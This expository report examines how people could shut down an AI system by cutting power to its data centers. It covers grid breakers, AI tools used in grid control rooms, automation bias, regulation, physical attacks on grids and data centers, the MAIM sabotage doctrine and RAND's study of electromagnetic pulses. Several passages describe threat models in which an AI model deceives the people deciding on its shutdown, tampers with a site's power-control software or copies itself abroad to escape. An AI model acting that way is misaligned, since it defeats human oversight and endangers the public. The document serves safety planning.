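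Some breakers open without an operator. A protective relay measures the current and voltage on a line and trips the breaker within a few hundredths of a second of a short circuit. Other relays disconnect customers when the grid's frequency falls too low, as they did in Spain in 2025. Relays use their own sensors and the substation's batteries, so they work even if the control room has lost contact with the substation. But they respond only to electrical problems, so a dangerous model would not trigger them.

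People can also open a breaker by hand. A crew at the substation can switch it from remote to local control, which blocks commands from the control room, and then trip it from a panel or with a mechanical release on the breaker itself. A spring in the breaker already stores the energy needed to open it. The crew can then open the isolating switches on either side and padlock them, which software cannot undo. However, most substations have no staff, so a crew might need an hour or more to arrive, and somebody has to tell them which breakers supply the site.

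### Tools that advise the operator

The table shows where the main uses of machine learning fall on this chain, roughly in order of how close they come to the breaker. The last tool, Conductor, acts inside the data center instead.

| Tool | User | What it works on | Status | Can it operate equipment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperQ | PJM | Applications to connect power plants | In use | No |
| Genie | California's grid operator | Requests to take lines and plants out of service | Pilot | No |
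| aLLarMa | Demonstration for control rooms | Summaries of grid information | Early stage | No |
| AINETUS | European project with RTE and TenneT | Suggested switching actions | Research | No |
| Qihang | State Grid in Jiaxing, China | Faults on local lines | In use | No, but it makes calls and sends work orders |
| Dispatch agent | State Grid in Xinchang, China | Power flowing the wrong way on local lines | Pilot | Yes |
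| Conductor | Data centers | A site's demand | Trials | It slows chips |

PJM's tool, HyperQ, is the least connected to breaker control. It was built by Tapestry, a project of Google's parent company, and checks whether applications to connect new power plants are complete, so an error could delay a plant but could not keep a data center's breaker closed. Latitude Media's *Tapestry is using AI to help PJM clear its interconnection backlog* reports that some applications run to 6,000 pages and that the tool finds errors in minutes instead of the usual weeks. PJM's *Over 700 New Generation Projects Accepted Into First Cycle* (2026) reports that PJM received 811 proposals for the current round of studies and will evaluate the tool's impact as the round proceeds.

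California's pilot is closer to daily operations. Power companies send the California Independent System Operator (CAISO) hundreds of requests a day to take equipment out of service. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* describes the pilot's software, Genie, as a set of programs built on language models. One extracts key terms from a request and flags discrepancies, another finds similar past outages, and others write nightly summaries. Staff began testing four of these programs separately in July 2025 because the supplier, OATI, worried that language models might invent facts.

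An OATI executive said that Genie would make California the first state to "actively manage power outages with AI". But *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, by CAISO's technology chief, Abdul-Rahman, and a senior adviser, Gopinathan, says that suggestions will stay advisory and that operators will make the final decision. OATI hoped to finish the integration by December 2025, but CAISO's *2025 Year in Review* still called the project a pilot.

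Even an advisory tool of this kind could affect a disconnection. If its summary wrongly listed one of a data center's supply lines as out for maintenance, a hurried operator might open only the breakers on the other lines and believe the data center was disconnected. An operator who checked the meter would see the mistake within seconds.

Alarms are a natural use for language models because even ordinary weather can set off a great many of them (Kroposki, 2025, *Generative AI for Grid Operations*). The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American research body, has an online demonstration called aLLarMa that turns grid information into short explanations. EPRI (2026) describes it as an early-stage tool that works on a single substation. In April 2026, the Fraunhofer research organization in Germany showed a control-room assistant that it had designed not to intervene in grid operations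 (VDE, 2026). *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, similarly describes machine learning as a source of forecasts and recommendations for operators.

### RTE's competitions

The most thorough public tests of software that chooses switching actions come from RTE, the French transmission operator. Since 2019 it has run competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network, in which programs operate a simulated grid. Most entrants use reinforcement learning. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) explains that RTE's researchers wanted an assistant for human operators, who had too much information to handle.

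*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) analyzes the 2020 competition. Each program had to run a grid for 24 separate weeks, making a decision every five minutes. It could switch lines, rearrange the connections inside substations and change the output of power plants. In one track, an automated opponent kept disconnecting heavily loaded lines. In the other, the share of renewable power varied. For each week, a program scored 0 if it did no better than taking no action and 80 if it kept the grid running to the end.

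A team from the Chinese technology company Baidu won both tracks, with average scores of 59 and 51, despite having no experience with power systems. Its program made some moves that the organizers called seemingly superhuman. But there were 9 weeks in the first track and 7 in the second that no program survived. Every program in the top ten that used machine learning simulated its top-ranked actions before choosing one, so the teams did not fully trust what the programs had learned. The runner-up in the second track used no machine learning. It tried 200 promising actions in a simulator and picked the best.

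Under the competition's rules, a simulated week ended in failure as soon as any customer lost power, and programs were not allowed to disconnect customers. A program trained this way learns to avoid any loss of demand, including the deliberate disconnection of a data center. Many teams also added a rule to reconnect lines as soon as possible after the opponent had cut them. If such a program controlled real breakers, it might reclose a line that people had opened on purpose, unless it had been instructed to leave the line open. Engineers could easily add that instruction, but they would have to anticipate the problem.

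In 2021 RTE tested whether programs could predict their own failures. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot et al., 2021) describes the competition, in which programs could warn an imaginary human operator that they were likely to fail. A warning counted only if it came between ten minutes and an hour before the blackout. Each program had an "attention budget" of at most three warnings, which recovered at 1.5 a day, because people stop listening to constant alarms.

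The two best programs each kept the grid running in 16 of 24 weeks. The winner gave a valid warning in 5 of its 8 failures and the runner-up in 4. In the winner's other three failures, its last warning came only ten minutes before the collapse, usually because an attack on an important line had left it no time. The programs were also poor at predicting which part of the grid would fail. The researchers concluded that the programs were not yet trustworthy enough and did not expect grid companies to deploy purely autonomous ones soon.

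Later progress has been mostly in method. A program that plans ahead by searching through possible moves, like the game-playing system AlphaZero, won in 2022, but *Learning to Run Power Networks* (August 2026) still runs its experiments on a simulated grid with 14 substations. Machine learning is attractive because rearranging a substation costs almost nothing compared with paying power plants to change their output, but there are too many combinations for conventional software to search in time (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). An assistant that was good at this could also help with a deliberate shutdown by finding ways to drop a gigawatt of demand without pushing up the voltage nearby.

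A European project worth about €4 million is trying to turn the research into a usable assistant called AINETUS. Its partners include RTE and the Dutch-German operator TenneT. The software suggests actions that an operator can adopt, and one component tries to predict when the advising program is about to fail. The project planned to install the parts together on a computer at RTE in April 2026 (Bessa, 2026, *AINETUS*). It also tests the assistant against simulated cyberattacks and measures how much users trust it, according to CORDIS, the EU's research information service.

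### Software that sends the command

The most autonomous known use of machine learning in a grid is in Xinchang County, in China's Zhejiang Province. On 12 June, solar panels there produced so much electricity that power began to flow backward, from local lines toward the main grid. Xinhua, the state news agency, reports that an AI dispatch agent responded at once by ordering hydropower units to stop and changing how five lines were operating. The agent was trained with reinforcement learning, like most entrants in RTE's competitions.

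This is a pilot in one county, on lines of 10,000 and 35,000 volts. It was meant to reduce the output of small power plants. Disconnecting a customer would be a more serious step, but the commands travel by the same route. A utility that lets software stop a hydropower unit has already done most of the engineering needed to let software control whether a factory or a data center stays connected.

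Elsewhere in Zhejiang, dispatchers in Jiaxing work with a "virtual chief dispatcher" called Qihang, which detects faults, drafts written switching orders, phones people with an automated voice and sends out work orders (China Daily, 2025). A human dispatcher still makes the decisions. However, if the calls and work orders go through the same software as the alarms, a fault in that software could cut the control room off from both its information and its crews. Dispatchers should have another way to reach the crews.

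China also has a gas-fired power station in Shanghai whose control system starts the turbines, connects them to the grid, adjusts their output and shuts them down without human intervention, according to CGTN's *China commissions first smart unmanned control system* (2025). That claim comes from the company that owns the plant. At an AI campus with its own power plant, staff who had let such a system run the turbines for years might hesitate when shutting them down manually, though they could still close the gas valve.

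These examples are easy to overrate because Chinese state media like to report firsts. Dialogue Earth, which covers China's environment, found that the country's grids mostly use AI to assist with decisions. Zhang Shuwei, an economist it interviewed, thought AI's impact would be limited even in that role.

### Software that reduces a data center's demand

A different kind of program reduces a data center's electricity use when the grid is short of power. In December 2025, engineers tested one called Conductor, from the Washington company Emerald AI, at a site in London. They simulated the surge in demand on Britain's grid during an England–Germany football match, when millions of people had switched on their kettles. Conductor slowed some of the site's most power-hungry chips and left the most urgent work running, according to The Executive Brief's *AI told a London data center to throttle*.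 Emerald planned to install the program in 2026 at a new data center in Northern Virginia with a live connection to the grid, in partnership with Nvidia and Digital Realty.

The commercial motive is strong. A 2025 Duke University study estimated that the US grid could take on another 76 gigawatts of demand if large users cut back for about 22 hours a year. Developers who promise to cut back may get connected to the grid years sooner.

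Conductor is designed to protect computing, so it would be poorly suited to shutting down an AI system. It chooses which jobs to slow, and it might well classify a dangerous model serving paying customers as urgent. An AI system that had taken over the site's computers might also be able to tamper with it. Conductor could still help with a planned shutdown. An operator that wanted to take a gigawatt off the grid could have the sites reduce their demand gradually, then open the breakers once the remaining load was small enough to disconnect safely. The utility's meters would show whether the sites were drawing less from the grid.

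### How operators could lose control and keep the switch

Nobody has publicly reported a case of an AI system blocking or reversing a human order to disconnect a load. Colgan and colleagues at Brown worry that an AI system might deliberately deceive the people deciding on a shutdown. Human authority could also weaken without deliberate deception, even if every breaker still worked.

Operators may see only what the software shows them. On 14 August 2003, a programming error stopped the alarm program at FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio, at 2:14 p.m. The screens did not show the failure, so the operators took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong. Between 3:05 and 3:41, three major lines sagged into trees and tripped. Neighboring companies phoned about problems, but the operators discounted the calls because they had no matching alarms. The regional grid operator might have noticed,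 but its state estimator was not working for much of the afternoon, partly because an analyst had forgotten to turn its automatic timer back on.

Shortly after 4:05 another line tripped and the failure spread. Within minutes about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had lost power. The joint task force that investigated the blackout found that disconnecting about 1,500 megawatts of customer demand around Cleveland and Akron in time might have prevented it. FirstEnergy's operators had the authority and the working switches to do that all afternoon, but they didn't know they needed to.

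The 2003 alarm failure did not involve machine learning, and a modern alarm system would be more likely to report its own failure. But a failure in a summary written by a language model could be harder to notice. Operators eventually become suspicious of a frozen screen, while a fluent summary looks complete even when it omits the one important alarm.

Operators may also defer to the software's advice, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in 1999 with students who monitored gauges in a simulated cockpit. Some had a computer that pointed out events and recommended actions. When the computer missed an event, those students noticed it 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students who had only the gauges. When it recommended a wrong action, they took it about 65 percent of the time, even though the gauges showed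 that it was a mistake.

In a related simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, every airline pilot who received a false engine-fire warning shut down the engine, although the other instruments showed no fire. In a later experiment with students, having a second person in the cockpit did not help much. These are old studies of aviation, and a grid operator often has colleagues in the room and more time to think. Still, an order to black out a data center would be rare, expensive and disputed. If the software predicted that the blackout would cause trouble, an operator would have a defensible reason to wait.

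The slowest of these changes is the loss of practice. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation takes over the routine work and leaves people the hardest cases, which they can handle only with the skill that the routine work used to give them. Good evidence of this from grids is scarce, and the closest recent evidence comes from medicine. After four Polish clinics introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel, the doctors' detection rate in examinations done without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The study was observational, so something else may have caused part of the fall.

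Utilities can guard against all three problems fairly cheaply. They can give operators a direct reading of the power at each large site that bypasses the alarm and summary software. They can also run drills with the advisory tools turned off. Sometimes they can send a crew to open a data center's breakers by hand, ideally when the site is due to test its generators anyway, and time the process so that operators can tell officials how long it takes.

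### The rules

In the United States, people still have to run the control rooms of the high-voltage grid. NERC's standards require certified operators and plans for disconnecting customers on an operator's command. One standard addresses the 2003 alarm failure by requiring a separate monitor that alerts operators when their alarm program has stopped. NERC has also published voluntary guidance on machine learning in real-time operations.

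None of these standards was written for software that makes its own decisions. Mondaq (2026) notes that it is unclear whether a utility would face the same penalties for a violation caused by an AI decision as for one caused by a person. NERC's cybersecurity standards are stricter. Any system with access to important control equipment must meet rules on access, changes and vulnerability testing, which is difficult for a model that its supplier updates often. Those rules were meant to keep out intruders, but they probably do more than any AI law to keep experimental AI agents away from circuit breakers on the American grid.

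NERC's standards apply mostly to the high-voltage grid. States regulate local lines, which supply many leased data centers. As of August 2026, no state utility commission had issued guidance on AI in utility operations, according to Mondaq. Only Arizona had opened a formal inquiry. It asked utilities how they used AI in forecasting, buying power and planning, and expected to hold a workshop in October. Utilities could answer those questions without disclosing a program that switches lines, like the one in Xinchang.

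The European Union's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in running the electricity supply. People who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it with a stop button or something similar. They must also remain aware of automation bias. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July moved them to 2 December 2027. The date is 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws.

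Under the Act, a tool that only prepares information for a human decision may not count as high-risk, even though the 2003 blackout began with missing information. The Act will also exempt most systems already in use when its duties take effect, until their design changes significantly. A European utility that installs a dispatch agent before December 2027 may therefore be able to run it for years without giving its operators a stop button.

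## Attacks on substations, power lines and data centers

A utility that disconnects a data center can reconnect it by closing a breaker, but an attack damages equipment, so everyone who depends on it has to wait for repairs. Since 2013 people have attacked substations and power lines in the United States and Germany, and in March 2026 Iranian drones struck data centers in the Gulf. As far as the public record shows, none of these attackers wanted to stop an AI system that people could no longer control. But in *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect governments to sabotage a rival country's dangerous AI project, in the extreme case by attacking its data centers or power plants. Past attacks are the best evidence of what such sabotage would achieve and whom it would hurt.

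### Three attacks on the electricity supply

| Attack | Who lost power | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Metcalf substation, California, April 2013 | Almost nobody | 27 days to repair the substation |
| Moore County, North Carolina, December 2022 | About 45,000 customers | About four days to restore supply |
| Southwest Berlin, January 2026 | About 45,000 households and 2,200 businesses | About four days to restore supply |

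At the Metcalf substation near San Jose, attackers hit 17 transformers and caused more than $15 million of damage. Grid operators prevented a major blackout by rerouting electricity and asking other power plants to produce more, so the attack did little to disrupt the electricity supply.

In Moore County, attackers damaged two substations on a December evening. Schools closed and the county imposed a curfew. An 87-year-old woman died during the outage, and the state's medical examiner later ruled her death a homicide.

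The Berlin attack damaged high-voltage cables on 3 January 2026, in freezing weather. Many homes lost heating as well as light, because boilers and pumps need electricity, and the blackout also hit hospitals and care homes. A letter in the name of the Vulkangruppe ("volcano group"), a far-left militant network, claimed responsibility. The letter objected to the fossil fuel industry and to AI data centers' growing electricity use, and apologized to the district's less wealthy residents. Its complaint about AI was mainly about energy consumption rather than loss of control.

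Most of the households that lost power in Moore County and southwest Berlin had no generator, but a well-run data center in either place could have kept computing throughout the outage, as the ones in Northern Virginia did when they lost a line. The 100-megawatt site described earlier, with fuel for two days, would have needed about 42 tanker deliveries to run for the other two days. It could probably have got them, because the roads were open in both places.

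Attacking the grid to stop an AI system would also be a serious crime. In the United States, causing major damage to an energy facility carries up to 20 years in prison, or life if someone dies. A defendant who claimed to be preventing a catastrophe would probably have to show that no lawful alternative existed. That would be hard, because a judge can order a data center's owner to cut power to a tenant's servers.

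### Why a transformer can take years to replace

Repairs can take far longer than four days if an attack destroys large transformers and the utility has no suitable spares. Hendrycks and colleagues note that transformers can take years to replace. In 2024 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated the wait for large ones at 80 to 210 weeks, or about one and a half to four years.

Much of the wait for a large transformer passes before anyone starts building it. Manufacturers design these transformers for particular places on the grid, with specific voltages, capacities and dimensions, so they keep few in stock. The core needs a special grade of steel that only a handful of companies make. Workers wind the copper coils largely by hand, dry the insulation for days and test the finished unit at high voltage. It can weigh several hundred tons, so delivery may require a special railcar and a survey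 of every bridge on the route. The United States imports most of its large transformers.

Utilities keep some spare transformers, have agreements to share them, and can sometimes repair a damaged one on site. That is why Metcalf was back in service after 27 days. But the spares are meant for occasional failures. If many transformers failed at once, utilities would have to wait for replacements from a few factories that are already busy with orders for new data centers.

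During a long repair, the grid operator might have to ration electricity across the area. Data centers with their own power could keep at least a few racks running, while families and small firms waited for a new transformer. Even for someone who cares only about stopping a particular computer, damaging shared equipment is therefore a much worse method than opening the breakers that serve its building.

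### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

The Gulf strikes hit the data centers themselves. The war began when the US and Israel attacked Iran, which retaliated against Gulf states that host American bases. Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). According to The Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*, Reuters called the strike in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) the first known military action to disrupt a major US technology company's data center.

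Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, divides its computers into regions. Each region contains several availability zones, each made up of one or more data centers. The zones are far enough apart that a fire or power failure in one should not affect the others. The UAE region has three zones.

On 1 March, at about 4:30 p.m. local time, objects struck an AWS data center in one of the UAE zones and started a fire. AWS wrote that "the fire department shut off power to the facility and generators", quoted in CRN's *‘Objects’ Strike, Spark Fire At AWS Data Center In The Middle East*. A longer copy of the notice, in the forum thread *Operational issue*, shows that AWS was still waiting for permission to turn the power back on five hours after the strike.

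This is a rare public account of outsiders cutting both grid and generator power at a large cloud data center. The firefighters did it within hours to make the building safe, and AWS needed their permission to restart. A government planning to shut down a dangerous AI system could learn from fire crews, who in many countries have experience making electrical equipment safe and clear authority to act in a burning building. But AWS wanted the fire out and had no reason to resist. It also did not report how long the shutdown took or what happened to the batteries.

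Shutting down the building did not stop most of the services that ran there. About three hours after the strike, AWS had moved most of them away from the zone without power, according to the copy of its notice in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). Its main storage service, S3, keeps data in several zones and is designed to survive the complete loss of one. A later notice copied by Pingoru reports that S3 worked normally until a second UAE zone was impaired, when errors increased. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that customers' standard recovery plans failed when two of the three zones were lost at once, because the plans assumed a local failure such as a fire or power outage.

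Customers whose programs ran only in the damaged zones had to restart them elsewhere. EnterpriseAM, a business news publisher, moved its website to another AWS region and restored the missing data by hand from its office systems. It reported that the ride-hailing company Careem, the delivery company Talabat and several payment and trading apps were working again, but the bank ADCB's app was still down.

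Sentivel's *Is Amazon Web Services down?* reproduces notices in which AWS strongly recommended that customers move to regions in the United States, Europe or Asia Pacific. AWS also gave priority to restoring the tools customers needed to copy their data out. If a dangerous AI agent had been running in an ordinary customer's account, AWS would have been helping it escape. A court or ministry that ordered a shutdown could tell the cloud company which account to block, whereas after an attack the company tries to save every customer's work.

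AWS customers in Bahrain had more time to leave. A nearby drone strike damaged one zone at the beginning of March, and AWS at first expected repairs to take at least a day. A second zone failed in April, which took the whole region offline, but most customers had already left. On 15 September AWS announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in the worst-hit UAE zone, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026).

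Unlike a power cut, physical destruction can therefore erase a model permanently, as it would have if one of those buildings had held the only copy of the model's weights. But developers normally keep copies in several places, and six weeks would be ample time to make another. Only customers with no backup elsewhere suffered permanent losses, which reflected poor planning and were unrelated to how dangerous their software was.

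The strikes may also lead to future data centers that are harder to attack. The UAE is considering dispersed, underground and blast-resistant buildings for a major AI project, according to a Reuters report in The Times of Israel, *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. Such buildings might also be harder for the UAE's own officials to enter and switch off in an emergency.

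### Deterring a dangerous AI project by threatening sabotage

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organization in San Francisco. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was running the data company Scale AI when the three wrote their paper. They named their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after mutual assured destruction (MAD), which restrained the nuclear powers in the Cold War.

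Hendrycks and colleagues consider a country racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work. The country could lose control of the system, which would endanger every other country, or keep control and perhaps become powerful enough to dominate them. Either way, rivals have a reason to disable the project before it succeeds. Sabotage would be fairly easy, they think, because a project depends on many people, programs and machines, and protecting all of them is very hard. A government that understood this would expect sabotage and hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues believe the great powers are already in this position, whether or not anyone has announced it.

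"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a ladder of increasingly aggressive actions: spying, covert sabotage, open cyberattacks on data centers or power plants, physical attacks, and finally a wider conflict. According to the paper, physical attacks are probably unnecessary. It recommends that governments make the ladder widely understood, so that nobody mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a war. It also recommends building large AI data centers far from cities to protect civilians.

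Under this proposal, it would be dangerous for a country to make its data centers invulnerable, because rivals could no longer disable them. Hendrycks and colleagues compare such protection to missile defense, which the United States and the Soviet Union limited by treaty in 1972. They also doubt that it would work. They estimate that building underground takes three to five times as long as building an ordinary data center and could raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could sabotage the site during construction. The UAE's plans, which were prompted by an ordinary war, suggest that governments will consider it anyway. A rival could hardly tell from outside whether a bunker protected bank records or an attempt to build superintelligence.

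MAIM would work best before anyone has lost control of an AI, because it uses threats to persuade governments not to start reckless projects. Once a misaligned system has copied itself abroad, the threat has failed and an attack on its original data center may achieve little. Hendrycks and colleagues also mention off-switches that several countries would control jointly. These would avoid most of the problems of an attack, because engineers could test them, the host country would have consented to their use, and nobody would need to damage a substation.

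### Escalation, detection and dispersed computing

One important weakness of the nuclear analogy is that MAIM requires a country to strike first, based on what it thinks a rival is about to build. Under MAD, a country promises to retaliate if attacked, so peace continues as long as nobody strikes first. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND criticized the comparison with nuclear deterrence in a 2025 commentary and warned that MAIM attacks could escalate. A nuclear power that lost its most valuable data centers to a foreign missile might well retaliate, even if the attacker had published an escalation ladder beforehand.

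Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that leaders who believe their country's survival is at stake will consider sabotage with or without a doctrine, and that agreed rules would make it less dangerous. This is a good reason for governments to talk to one another about AI emergencies, but a weaker reason to expect restraint, because each side would still have to trust the other not to escalate beyond less severe attacks.

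An attack on a data center in another country would be hard to justify under international law. The United Nations Charter prohibits the use of force except in self-defense against an armed attack or with the Security Council's permission, and training an AI model is not an armed attack. Some governments and lawyers accept self-defense against an attack that is about to happen, but a forecast of what a model might do would rarely meet that test. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981, the Security Council unanimously condemned the raid. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that Iraq then began a larger and more secret effort to make a nuclear weapon. An AI developer that survived an attack might also expand its work and hide it better.

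The attacker also has to know whether a data center is training a dangerous model. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that MAIM has an observability problem, because rivals may miss a dangerous advance or mistakenly detect one. Large data centers are visible from space, but satellite images, like electricity meters, reveal little about the model being trained inside. A government might act too late if it waited for certainty, or destroy computers that store hospital records if it acted on suspicion.

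Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage gives countries a reason to accept inspections. They suggest that AI systems could eventually do the inspecting, so that no foreign official would see a company's secrets. Inspections would solve much of the problem. But a country that agreed to them would have accepted most of what an arms control treaty requires, and it is unclear how much the threat of attack would then add.

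Developers can also spread their computers across many linked campuses. A company that trains a model this way can resume without the damaged campuses, so an attacker would have to hit most of them, and an attack that large would look more like a war than a limited strike. Hendrycks and colleagues mention less centralized AI development as something for the far future. The largest projects may stay centralized for some years, since they still depend on big campuses, but a finished model can already run on a single server.

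Past sabotage suggests that the delay could be short. Hendrycks and colleagues compare covert attacks on AI to Stuxnet, the malicious program that probably destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant. Iran replaced them and continued to enrich uranium. A delay of a few months might still be valuable if people used it to negotiate or to make an AI system safer, but it would be worth much less if the project restarted in secret with fewer precautions.

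RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) have since proposed a different approach in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They argue that the United States should prepare to withstand whatever advanced AI brings, without trying to win the race or slow it down. Mueller was also a critic of MAIM. Resilience would reduce the harm from both grid attacks and hostile AI systems, and stockpiling spare transformers would not be mistaken for an act of war.

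### A nuclear electromagnetic pulse

The most extreme proposal is to disable electronics over a huge area with nuclear weapons. A nuclear explosion high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can create damaging voltages in wires and circuits on the ground. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper (Vermeer, 2025), examined whether the United States could use this against an AI system that had spread around the world and threatened humanity. Vermeer excluded cutting power to data centers because it is too local for such a case, and physical strikes on power plants and computing sites because they would be difficult to carry out worldwide.

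A pulse would need many explosions too. Vermeer estimates that one would produce a strong field, more than 75 percent of the maximum, over roughly 100,000 square kilometers, an area about the size of Iceland. Covering the contiguous United States would take about 50 to 100. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometers of land, so covering a tenth of it would take

$$\frac{0.1\times150{,}000{,}000}{100{,}000}=150$$

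explosions. The number would be smaller if a weaker field were enough, but nobody knows how strong the field has to be.

Vermeer thinks the damage is probably impossible to predict without setting off a pulse. The damage depends on the wiring, the building, the design of each device and whether the device is switched on. Ordinary building materials weaken the pulse considerably, and those in large data centers may weaken it even more. The most famous test, an American explosion over the Pacific in 1962, put out some streetlights in Hawaii about 900 miles away. The test is poor evidence about modern computers, which use far smaller circuits but often have some protection against static electricity.

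An electromagnetic pulse might damage the power grid more than the computers. In that case, the main effect would be an enormous blackout, which data centers with working generators would withstand better than the public. People would also lose the equipment they needed to find and fight any remaining copies of the AI system.

For that reason, Vermeer argues that a pulse would make sense only if it harmed the AI system's ability to achieve its goals more than it harmed people's ability to survive and respond. Other nuclear powers would also have to believe that the explosions were aimed at an AI system. Unless the United States convinced them of this beforehand, the explosions would look like the start of a nuclear war and might provoke one.

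Vermeer also considers shutting down the global internet and releasing specialized AI programs to hunt the rogue one. He concludes that none of the three options is likely to be reliable. He recommends that governments coordinate and plan before a crisis, and he puts the most weight on preventing an AI system from spreading around the world.
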